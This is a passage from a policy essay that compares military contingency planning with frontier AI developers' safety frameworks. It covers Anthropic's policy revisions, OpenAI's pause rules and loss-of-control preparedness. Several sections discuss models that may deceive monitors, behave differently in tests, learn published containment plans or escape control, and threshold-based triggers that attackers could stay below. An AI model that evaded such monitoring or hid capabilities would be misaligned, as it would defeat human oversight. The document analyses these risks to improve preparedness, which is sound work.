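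This weakens the call for branches that would repair a dangerous model, but not for branches that would stop one. Engineers know how to revoke access, withdraw a product, isolate servers and end a training run, and they can practise these steps. A company can learn something even from the empty branch, just as a staff officer who found that the only route crossed a river with one bridge and no ford would want the commander to know before the division set out.

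Military planning is an especially weak excuse for thin safety plans. Grant could set the goal and leave the method to Sherman because Sherman had several methods that worked. An AI developer that states a goal and leaves the method to people who do not have one has written a research agenda, which may be well worth having but will not help in an emergency.

Armies can also lose a battle and recover. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that learning by trial and error may not be possible with AI, because losing control of AIs more powerful than ourselves would be irreversible and probably catastrophic. The possibility of a final mistake, which MIRI used as an argument against improvisation, also counts against branches, since people usually turn to a branch after an assumption has failed. At RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for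 AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. In that case, a branch that starts when the failure is obvious would start too late.

One reply is that most failures will not be like that. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes a wide middle range of AI accidents that cost millions to billions of dollars but fall well short of national catastrophe. It draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, however good the safety devices are. Developers will need branches for these accidents whatever they believe about extinction.

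For failures that really would be final, the better reply is to move the decision point earlier. Hastings-Woodhouse wants staff to report a dangerous capability when it is still significantly below the level at which a project must stop. Similarly, the commander in the river crossing example has to choose at the crossroads, before reaching the bank. Irreversibility therefore changes when a branch has to start, but it leaves a reason to write one and removes most of the excuse for improvising.

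### Rivals

Nobody can order OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to change course together, as a general can order two divisions, yet what one developer ought to do in a crisis depends on what the others do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how organisations would respond together if prevention failed. In a crisis, people would be having the important conversations for the first time, or without knowing one another's reasoning.

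Suppose two developers each sincerely write the same branch into their plans: "We will pause if the other one pauses." Both would be following their plans whether they both paused or both continued, and since neither is pausing today, both continuing is more likely. The branches achieve nothing if they are written separately and kept private. If each company could read the other's, they could at least agree on a date to pause. Mengesha proposes this sort of "note-exchange", in which organisations disclose beforehand what they would do and how they would decide.

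Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players invest together to avoid a catastrophe. When players don't know where the threshold for catastrophe is, or how bad crossing it would be, cooperation collapses, even among those who want it and understand the stakes. Laboratory games only roughly resemble a race between companies, but AI developers don't know where their thresholds are either.

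*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger version of the objection, arguing that a firm with a duty to its shareholders cannot bear the cost of restraint alone. It points out that Anthropic's rewritten framework makes any slowdown depend on rivals taking verifiable measures. "Cannot" seems too strong, since Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections without compelling evidence that it needed them. But a company may pay for extra security on its own and still refuse a six-month pause.

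Rivalry therefore weakens the argument that a company should write its own branch for a long pause. It doesn't weaken the argument for branches covering a stolen model or agents that have broken out of a test, because a company can respond to those without waiting for a competitor. Rivalry is also a weaker excuse than developers might hope. "Our rivals would not stop" is a planning assumption, and a company could write it down, say what would show it to be false, and decide what to do in that case.

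Several people have proposed substitutes for the missing chain of command. Mengesha proposes a registry, run by a public authority, where developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and overlaps. A company might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its declared trigger occurred. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to speed up work on technology for verifying agreements between parties that don't trust each other.

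Hastings-Woodhouse examines the most drastic substitute, a single project under the US government, without taking a position on whether it should exist. Congress would give the project's board the authority to refuse to train a new model, and the project would prepare response plans for events such as the theft of a model or a rival country's success. This would restore a single chain of command within the US, but China would still be outside it.

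### Opponents and secrets

Armies rehearse against opponents whose needs and limits they roughly understand, but an AI developer may not know whether it faces a thief, a foreign intelligence service, a customer or its own model. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which players advised a US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI or somebody else.

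So a branch written without knowing the cause may work for a company that is cutting off access and preserving evidence, but it won't work for a government deciding whom to threaten. A government's branch for this event would have to begin by working out who was responsible.

If the model is the opponent, it may also distort the indicators used to monitor it. Somani and colleagues report no clear consensus on the best warning signs for loss of control, and they warn that models may behave differently in tests than in use. A military patrol inspecting a bridge can make mistakes, but its presence doesn't make the bridge look sounder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These are sensible things to look for, but an AI that is good at them would be the hardest to catch, and a clean result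 might reassure people when the danger is greatest.

Armies have always faced enemies who deceive them, so AI developers' situation differs in degree. Much of a rehearsal also teaches people about their own side, such as who holds the passwords and whether the off switch works, and those lessons are useful whoever the opponent is. OpenAI says it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, according to an Axios report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). When the opponent is unfamiliar, there is less reason to write branch plans tied to one detailed scenario. There is also less excuse for throwing plans away, because Eisenhower's willingness to do so assumed that the planners already knew the problem well.

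Secrecy raises a different difficulty. Armies hide their war plans, whereas many critics want to read the developers' safety plans. Some public bodies do explain their triggers openly. Auckland Council tells residents that when hazards such as floods become more frequent than an agreed level, it will change course before serious damage occurs. The sea cannot exploit that information. A hacker who knew exactly how much suspicious activity would make a developer cut off an account could stay just below that level. A model trained on public text might even learn the published plan for containing it. (That last worry is speculative, though it would be an embarrassing way to lose.)

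In Mengesha's registry, the scenarios could be widely available, with the responses restricted to the authority and the organisations involved. The need for secrecy is therefore a reason to publish less detail, but it does not weaken the case for writing branches.

The Axios report suggests why outsiders may still want somebody to check AI developers' plans. It says executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately preparing for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, mainly by educating members of Congress. The companies may well have other plans for the catastrophe itself.

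### Who sets the mission

A commander gets the mission from a government and can't keep the proceeds of a victory, whereas an AI company chooses its own mission and earns money by going ahead. The people at the company who decide whether a risk is acceptable may therefore become richer if they accept it.

Mengesha explains in economic terms why AI developers avoid clear triggers. Companies are rewarded for speed and market position, while the benefits of resilience are spread across society. Vague commitments preserve a company's bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and a precise trigger reduces its managers' discretion. A false alarm also damages the company's credibility.

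RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers a separate set of 26 games, held between April 2025 and May 2026, in which players repeatedly raised the concern that a few AI companies could resist oversight and gain power rivalling that of governments. RAND recommends that governments learn to evaluate advanced AI themselves instead of relying on developers' reports. Worries expressed in a two-hour game are not evidence of how companies behave, but Mengesha's argument about incentives does not depend on them.

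Jackson gives the best reply, arguing that a firm that manages AI accidents well keeps more of the benefits and could overtake a competitor that reached advanced AI first but suffered more damage. This gives a company a selfish reason to write branches, or contingency plans, for accidents that would hurt its own business. That incentive is weaker when people outside the company would bear most of the loss.

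AI developers still need branches, or contingency plans, but the profit motive makes it doubtful that a company would carry them out. The profit motive is an even stronger objection to citing mission command as an excuse, because a company that chooses its own purpose and judges its own work is claiming the freedom mission command gives subordinates without having a superior to answer to.

### Assumption-Based Planning

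Some planning methods look for weak assumptions, as military planners do, but can be used by a company that doesn't operate like an army. The closest to military practice is Assumption-Based Planning, which RAND developed for the US Army as the Cold War ended and forecasts based on existing trends stopped being useful. RAND also recommends it to non-military organisations in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

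*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out five steps. Planners list the assumptions whose failure would significantly change the plan. They look for plausible events that could break each one within the planning period. They choose signposts, which are indicators that an assumption is becoming more or less secure. They take shaping actions to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be better. They also take hedging actions to prepare the organisation in case an assumption fails anyway. To find these, planners imagine that the assumption has already failed and ask what they would wish they had done.

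A signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake, which Dewar and colleagues admit is difficult. The Army assumed, for example, that it would keep a primary role in maintaining global stability. United Nations intervention to settle one conflict would not show that this assumption had failed, and neither would intervention in the next seven. Planners have to judge how many such events would amount to a clear sign. An AI developer would have the same trouble deciding how many deceptive answers showed that a model was deceptive.

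Dewar and colleagues also retell a story about the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The platform made sense only if gas prices held up, and these depended partly on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35 per cent of the continent's gas and oil from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners asked what a political thaw would look like and named people who might lead one, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Agenbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Agenbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The appointment was an excellent signpost, but Dewar and colleagues had no details of what Shell did next and presumed that it followed its prepared responses.

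Shell's experience shows that a private company with competitors can use the method. But Shell was watching for threats to its profits, while an AI developer would sometimes have to give up profit in response to its signposts. The objections about rivals and incentives therefore still apply. The lack of tested methods is less of a problem here, because planners who worked through a failed assumption would discover a missing fallback early enough to start research on one.

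Another limitation is that assumption-based planning is designed to improve existing plans. Dewar and colleagues found it more useful on mature plans, since vague ones reveal few of the trade-offs behind them. Analysts can recover some unstated assumptions from interviews and internal documents, but a company with a thin plan would learn little from the method. Dewar and colleagues also concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. They judged theirs by whether planners found it useful, which is a fairly low bar.

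### Adaptive policy pathways

Water managers in the Netherlands have to make expensive decisions without knowing how high the sea will rise. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) describes a method in which planners assume that any measure may eventually stop meeting its objective as conditions change. The point at which a measure stops meeting its objective is called its adaptation tipping point. Planners map several routes, often drawn like a metro map, that show which measures could take over from each one. The plan contains actions for now, options for later, and signals for when to switch.

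A signal has to leave enough time to act before the tipping point. Suppose a dike works until the sea has risen 50 centimetres, a new barrier takes ten years to build, and the sea is rising by one centimetre a year. The authority must start building when the rise reaches 40 centimetres, or 30 if the sea is rising twice as fast.

AI capabilities may grow by doubling, in which case the signal to start building a safeguard has to come much earlier. Fist and colleagues put the doubling time at about seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity. Suppose a safeguard takes ten months to build. With a five-month doubling time, capability doubles twice in that period, so the developer has to start when its models have reached a quarter of the dangerous level. With a seven-month doubling time, it has to start at about 37 per cent. A model at a quarter of the dangerous level may look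 harmless, so it will probably be hard to get funding for the safeguard.

The calculation requires knowing where the dangerous level is and measuring progress towards it, and nobody can yet do either for AI. Water managers can measure water levels without worrying about deception, and they know how to build barriers. So adaptive pathways are still open to the objections about untested methods and deceptive opponents. But they handle irreversible failure better than an ordinary military branch plan does, because they are designed to make people act before the tipping point and avoid choices that rule out alternatives.

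*Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* examines who should monitor what, when and for whom if several organisations share a plan. AI developers could use an answer, but the approach relies on organisations learning together, and competitors have less reason to do that than public bodies that share a river.

Mengesha and colleagues propose planning around response capabilities instead of searching for signals. They start from a British forecast that failed. Influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. They want governments to consider a wide range of AI crises and identify the capabilities that would help in many of them, such as finding and shutting down a model that has copied itself to rented computers. The method works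 without a forecast or a known opponent. But as they acknowledge, it helps planners decide which capabilities to have, not when to act, so a government or company that used it would still need indicators and decision points.

### RAND's present view

RAND now applies its experience of war games to AI crises, and its position is close to that of the people who want written branches. Its *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding across RAND's work that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. RAND is also looking for "no regret" investments, which would be worth making even if the feared event never happened.

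In the rogue-AI exercise run by Smith and colleagues, many players thought existing capabilities could not deal with the attack. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan before the crisis. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and recommended that developers set escalation procedures and train on them regularly. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* adds that governments should form partnerships with AI developers before a crisis.

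Much of this evidence is what players said after simulated emergencies, but the capability study by Mengesha and colleagues gives some independent support. The team rated 13 of 65 government capabilities and judged that a competent government could not improvise 12 of them in time. In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 had no realistic substitute, so lacking any one of those could make the whole response fail. The ratings are the team's own, with at most two per capability, and the team presents them more as illustrations of the method than as findings. Still, a government that has never inspected a developer's computers is unlikely to learn how during an emergency.

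## What AI developers' published safety policies contain

AI developers have published some branches, meaning responses prepared in advance. Most deal with failures that a company can notice and fix quickly, such as a new jailbreak or a training run that reaches the internet. The harder case is a model that becomes dangerous before its developer has built the protections it needs. Anthropic had a written branch for that case but removed it in February 2026. OpenAI has a rule that it must stop, but it said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document that contains the rule.

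In a safety framework, the capability threshold is an indicator. The promised protections are part of the base plan, because the company expects to have them ready. A branch would cover what the company does if those protections are late or don't work.

### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

The table shows what the two companies have published under each heading a military planner might look for. Anthropic's row comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's row comes mainly from its *Preparedness Framework* and its own summary of that document, both from April 2025. The entry on OpenAI's view of rivals relies on Fortune (2025). The entries on resources and restarting are later additions, reported in August 2026 by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and by Infosecurity Magazine,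 in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

| Developer | Purpose | Stated assumptions | Indicators or thresholds | Decision point | Named decider | Prepared action if safeguards fall short | Resources reserved | Sequel after a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" | If one company pauses alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" | Four capability thresholds, such as AI that can "fully substitute" for its research staff | A Risk Report "every 3-6 months" | "The CEO and RSO will make the ultimate determination" | "delay AI development and deployment as needed", in two cases that depend on rivals | Not found, though one officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources" | Not found |
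| OpenAI | "Safeguard against severe harms" | A rival may release a similarly dangerous model first | High ("could amplify existing pathways to severe harm") and Critical ("unprecedented new pathways") | Before release at High, "during development" at Critical | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and the company's leadership decides | No release at High, and a halt to development at Critical, until safeguards are sufficient | About 20 per cent extra computing for monitoring | A condition for restarting: paused work must meet a new security standard |

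Anthropic's policy specifies who approves its Risk Reports, which set out the dangers of its models and whether the company thinks the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the RSO in the table), an employee who carries out the policy, approve each report. If Anthropic's case rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that helps to choose the board) must approve the report too. This resembles the U.S. Army's practice of sending greater risks to more senior officers, although the trust is still part of Anthropic's own arrangements.

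The policies' equivalent of a military decision point is weaker. Reports are due every few months, whereas the timing of a military decision point depends on how long the response takes. Anthropic also promises to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, but this commitment covers models it already uses internally.

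Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third covers models that could sabotage an organisation that relies on them, including Anthropic itself. The fourth covers models that automate research. Anthropic would treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

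In July Anthropic decided that this threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research enormously while other sources of progress slowed by about as much, so that overall progress looked normal. Its reason was that the trend might well continue without accelerating. This is sensible, but it means that the company's research could come to depend on its models without the threshold being crossed. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds might help, but Version 3.4 does not add any.

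Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains the most useful list of the company's planning assumptions. The report's stated limitations include the possibilities that models have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, that their abilities or tendencies change suddenly as they grow, and that they recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. For each possibility, a staff officer would ask what the company should do if it turned out to be true.

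Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its February 2025 version, sets Critical Capability Levels and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. When a test gives a warning, staff assess how close the model is and then draw up a response plan. A September 2025 revision added a level for harmful manipulation and dealt more fully with models that might resist their operators' control. Early warning gives people time to act, which is good practice, but in military terms a response plan drawn up after the warning is an ordinary crisis plan, because a branch is prepared beforehand.

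### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic had a much firmer promise. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, traces the promise to the original 2023 policy, in which Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

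An earlier edition of Anthropic's policy also covered what would happen if the protections were not ready, in a section titled "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". Anthropic would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance as the missing safeguards, such as blocking some of the model's answers or handing dangerous subjects to a less capable model. If these were not enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a safer one. If the danger was theft, it would delete the model's weights (the files that hold what the model has learned). It could bring a withdrawn model back once it had met the required standard.

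That provision was a good example of a branch. It assumed that safeguards would be ready when a model needed them, and a capability assessment would show whether they were. If they were not, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide on interim measures, which ranged from mild to severe, with a condition for returning to normal. However, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its own requirements if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protections and became a serious danger to the world. In that case, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

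Anthropic's announcement said the new policy was meant to keep what had worked and improve what had not. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to make its own models acceptably safe whatever anyone else did. It dropped that promise because, it argues, the world could become less safe if a careful company stopped and careless ones carried on. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. Karnofsky's worry that a bad commitment would be hard to escape also supports dropping the promise.

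Measurement had also become difficult. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote on its policy updates page that it judged its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, not to have crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It added that this was increasingly hard to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

Precise rules had caused trouble before. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Another set had not been designed to show that a model was at least a sixfold increase in effective computing power below a threshold, the margin the policy required. Anthropic concluded that nobody could yet predict such margins confidently and dropped the sixfold figure. It also extended the interval between tests to six months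 because it had found that the three-month interval led to rushed work.

These are good reasons to avoid false precision about tests, and they support part of the case against detailed plans. They are weaker reasons for removing the response to missing safeguards, because blocking answers, switching to an older model and deleting files do not depend on predicting how the next model will behave. Anthropic could have kept these steps and made them optional, like a branch in a military plan.

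Anthropic remains free to pause, which it made explicit in April 2026 after readers found the new wording unclear. In version 3.4 it goes a little further, saying that in cases the policy does not cover, it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This is reassuring, but an organisation that is free and willing to pause may still not have worked out who would stop which systems, and in what order.

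### Whether the appendix on competitors is a branch

The commitments to delay are now in an appendix on competitors, which covers three situations.

- If Anthropic is in the lead, with clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The commitment lapses if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
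- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model, or about to have one, can make that kind of argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. It won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, its term for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model that crossed only the threshold for novel biological weapons would not trigger them, however little competition Anthropic had. Anthropic would still have to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones, and extend them to more uses, but it has not committed to stopping if those protections prove too weak.

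The conditions also don't cover what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. The first commitment doesn't apply in a close race, and the second doesn't apply if even one rival with a comparable model is careless, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about the safety work of all of them. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence of a lasting lead when competitors are this close, and evidence about every serious competitor's safety work would be even harder to get.

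Anthropic's base plan assumes that holding back alone would achieve little, and the appendix contains branches for two ways in which that assumption might be wrong. The appendix includes an indicator (evidence about competitors) and a prepared response (delay), and the RSO approves decisions about development. It mainly lacks a decision point. Anthropic doesn't say how long it would need to gather the evidence, or when it would have to start in order to have an answer before training a highly capable model.

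The appendix has no branch for the failure of Anthropic's own safeguards. In the river-crossing example, this would be like the division preparing for the neighbouring division to stop but not for the bridge to be down. The neighbour's movements matter to the commander, but planning for them does not give him another way across the river.

The rule for ending a delay is also odd. Suppose Anthropic stops because it is far ahead and cannot yet show that its new model is safe. Five months later a rival catches up. Under the first commitment Anthropic may continue, although its model is no safer than before. Anthropic would reply that the danger has arrived anyway and that a careful company should stay at the frontier, and it may be right. But a military staff would prepare a sequel for this situation in advance, rather than expect a commander to decide on the day.

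Since July, Anthropic has added commitments with clearer triggers outside the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable and says he believes that safe AI is possible, but "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This commitment includes a response, stopping, and it is obvious who would make the decision. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects in effect that the indicator is missing, because he sees no explanation of why Anthropic would find out in time if the belief were wrong.

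Two other promises are better. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. Anthropic also postponed the main training run for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. This makes January a decision point with a date and a prepared alternative.

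### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic also introduced a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* with the February rewrite, which lists goals with target dates. It calls them public goals against which it will grade itself, not hard commitments. It hopes that publishing them will force departments with other priorities to cooperate, as it believes the old ASL-3 target did.

Anthropic's record so far is mixed. It wanted an automated system that could find as many jailbreaks as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined, and it finished the system on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). But it postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" security research from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the staff for more immediate security work. It also said it had become sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within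 one or two years, and it dropped a planned goal on data retention, saying that other internal processes would advance the work.

An outsider learns more from these notes than from most corporate plans, because they show how assumptions changed and how Anthropic responded. The doubt about isolated networks is especially useful. Under Dewar and colleagues' method, it would count as a warning about any safeguard that depended on them.

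In its goals of May 2026, Anthropic thought it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expected to have achieved most of its goals by then, but its broadest security programme, a long list of improvements against theft or sabotage of its models, had a target date of 1 July 2027. If the early date proved right and the programme finished on schedule, the company would reach the dangerous capability months before the protections were complete. Military planners would write a branch for that case, but the roadmap includes only the hope of finishing on time or early.

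Anthropic revised the goals on 19 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), it now aims to publish a proposal on government support for outside evaluators by 15 December and a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January. If it decides against publishing the framework, it will explain why. This is a small commitment, but few of the older goals came with a planned response to missing them.

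Anthropic says it redacted the public version of the roadmap to protect its intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its defences. It says all full-time employees, the board and the trust can read the complete version, so the company may have detailed branches that it has not published. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have them too, since their published frameworks are unlikely to be their only plans. Outsiders can learn from the published texts which branches a developer is willing to be held to, but they cannot conclude that it has no others.

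Some smaller branches are public. In October 2024, while building its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic described how it would deal with a new jailbreak. Staff would start on a patch. If no patch was immediately available, they would change the model's instructions to reinforce its safety limits and send cases needing judgement to human reviewers. Anthropic called the description non-binding, but it closely resembles a branch in a military plan.

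### OpenAI's rules for stopping

OpenAI has kept a rule for stopping development, though it has loosened its rules for release. Its first framework, published in December 2023, scored the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or lower, and could not further develop any model that scored above "high". In April 2025 it replaced these scores with the High and Critical thresholds. Fortune reported at the time that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

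OpenAI's exception and Anthropic's appendix both let rivals' conduct affect the company's own rules, but they start from opposite defaults. OpenAI is supposed to hold back but may relax its rules if a competitor goes first. Anthropic may go ahead but promises to hold back if competitors are far behind or careful. On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is safer because someone has to justify proceeding.

The rule came into use in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) read the framework as committing OpenAI to pause development at that level while it worked out further safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, the first of the company's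 models to do so.

By then the document was already under revision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of it dated back to 2023 and that OpenAI's models were now approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it described. The framework required OpenAI to stop at Critical but left the safeguards that would allow it to restart for later. This is roughly what Moltke would predict, and an advocate of thin plans could fairly say that safeguards specified in 2023 would have been the wrong ones. Still, the instruction to stop was useful because it didn't depend on predicting the right safeguards.

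The newest material is much more specific. On 18 November, OpenAI published safeguards for models at three stages (research, internal use and external use), according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and if monitoring finds that one has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the work automatically. For research workloads, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

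The automatic stop is a branch decided in advance. The assumption is that the network is closed, the indicator is any sign of contact with the internet, and the machine stops without waiting for a person. The 35-second halt starts only when someone orders it. In August, OpenAI's new monitoring was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If an alert took that long, nearly all the delay would come before the order.

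### Outside assessments and the developers' replies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, it collected evidence on seven companies under 33 indicators in six areas, and a panel of independent experts assigned letter grades. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company got more than a D in existential safety, the area that covers preparations for AI at or beyond human level. One reviewer wrote that none of the companies had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for keeping such systems under control.

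In the December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C, and again no company scored above a D on existential safety. The grades support the critics' general complaint. They are less useful for judging whether branches are missing, because the reviewers also considered other things, such as research on controlling AI, and each grade is a matter of expert judgement. The reviewers also relied largely on public material and companies' survey answers, so good unpublished plans might not have counted. A Google DeepMind spokesperson had made much the same point in July, saying that the assessment left out some of the company's safety work.

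MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (April 2025) objects to the design of the frameworks, arguing that companies which rely on thresholds are too confident that they will recognise a dangerous model and respond in time. Better branches would not fully answer this objection, since a branch also waits for an indicator. Anthropic's difficulty in ruling out automated research ten months later is some evidence for MIRI's view. OpenAI's experience with Astra is evidence against it, because the company's tests gave a warning before it released the model.

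Anthropic's February change drew separate criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, who argued that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give assurance about the risks. Mowshowitz reproduces the complaint in a longer list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and reports that Amodei answered it directly. Amodei's answer included a list of costly choices that Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering out biological information aggressively and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies.

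The answer is relevant to whether Anthropic can be trusted to use its discretion well, just as a subordinate's record is relevant to how much freedom a commander should give them. But it doesn't show what the company will do next time. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, thinks its risk reports are revealing and sometimes embarrassing to the company. He also says that METR, a research group that tests AI models, questioned the latest report's method but agreed that the risk was low.

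### What the law requires

Several laws now require frameworks like these, and GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary policies served as a foundation for them.

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards, protect unreleased models from theft, and identify and respond to serious safety incidents. The incident requirement comes close to requiring branches, but developers must only describe how they respond, and the law lets them decide what the response is. They don't have to plan a fallback for each major assumption or name a point at which they would stop. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version with their reasons.

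New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims and also requires developers to report serious incidents.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks their models pose to society, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets out how to comply. Signatories write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and don't go ahead with a model that exceeds it. The code lists possible responses, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The European Commission can also request these measures, so somebody outside the company has a part in the decision.

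Legal duties can have the perverse effect of splitting a developer's safety policy into separate documents. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework because, it explains, its own policy uses a plain-language idea of catastrophic risk while the law has specific definitions. Calvin calls this framework a weaker alternative, with no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one document for the law and another "for real". OpenAI also has a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, whose revisions ConductAtlas (2026) tracks.

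A good reason for this separation is that a company will promise less if it could be fined for breaking any promise in its framework, which is Karnofsky's point about commitments in a legal setting. A compliance document is therefore a poor place to look for branches, and a law requiring detailed branches might lead developers to write very cautious ones. Regulators who wanted to know what a developer would actually do could ask to see its internal plans in confidence, as Mengesha proposed for his registry.

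Amodei has asked Congress to do more than require developers to publish their safety policies. Mathur describes Amodei's proposal as requiring companies to assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, with government agencies or licensed testers checking the results. Regulators could then block the training or the release if they found the risk unacceptable. Mission command assumes a superior who can reject a subordinate's plan, and the proposal would give American developers such a superior, which they now lack.

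## How AI developers responded to unplanned events in 2026

No American developer had a superior of that kind in 2026, so when models did things nobody had planned for, each company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. If the companies improvised well, a defender of thin plans can fairly ask what written branches would have added. Four decisions between July and September are a reasonable test of how well they improvised.

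Most of the dates below come from the companies' own accounts, chiefly OpenAI's August post announcing its first pause, its later *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Decision | Event | Company noticed | Company acted | Who decided | Trigger or action in an earlier document | Condition for resuming |
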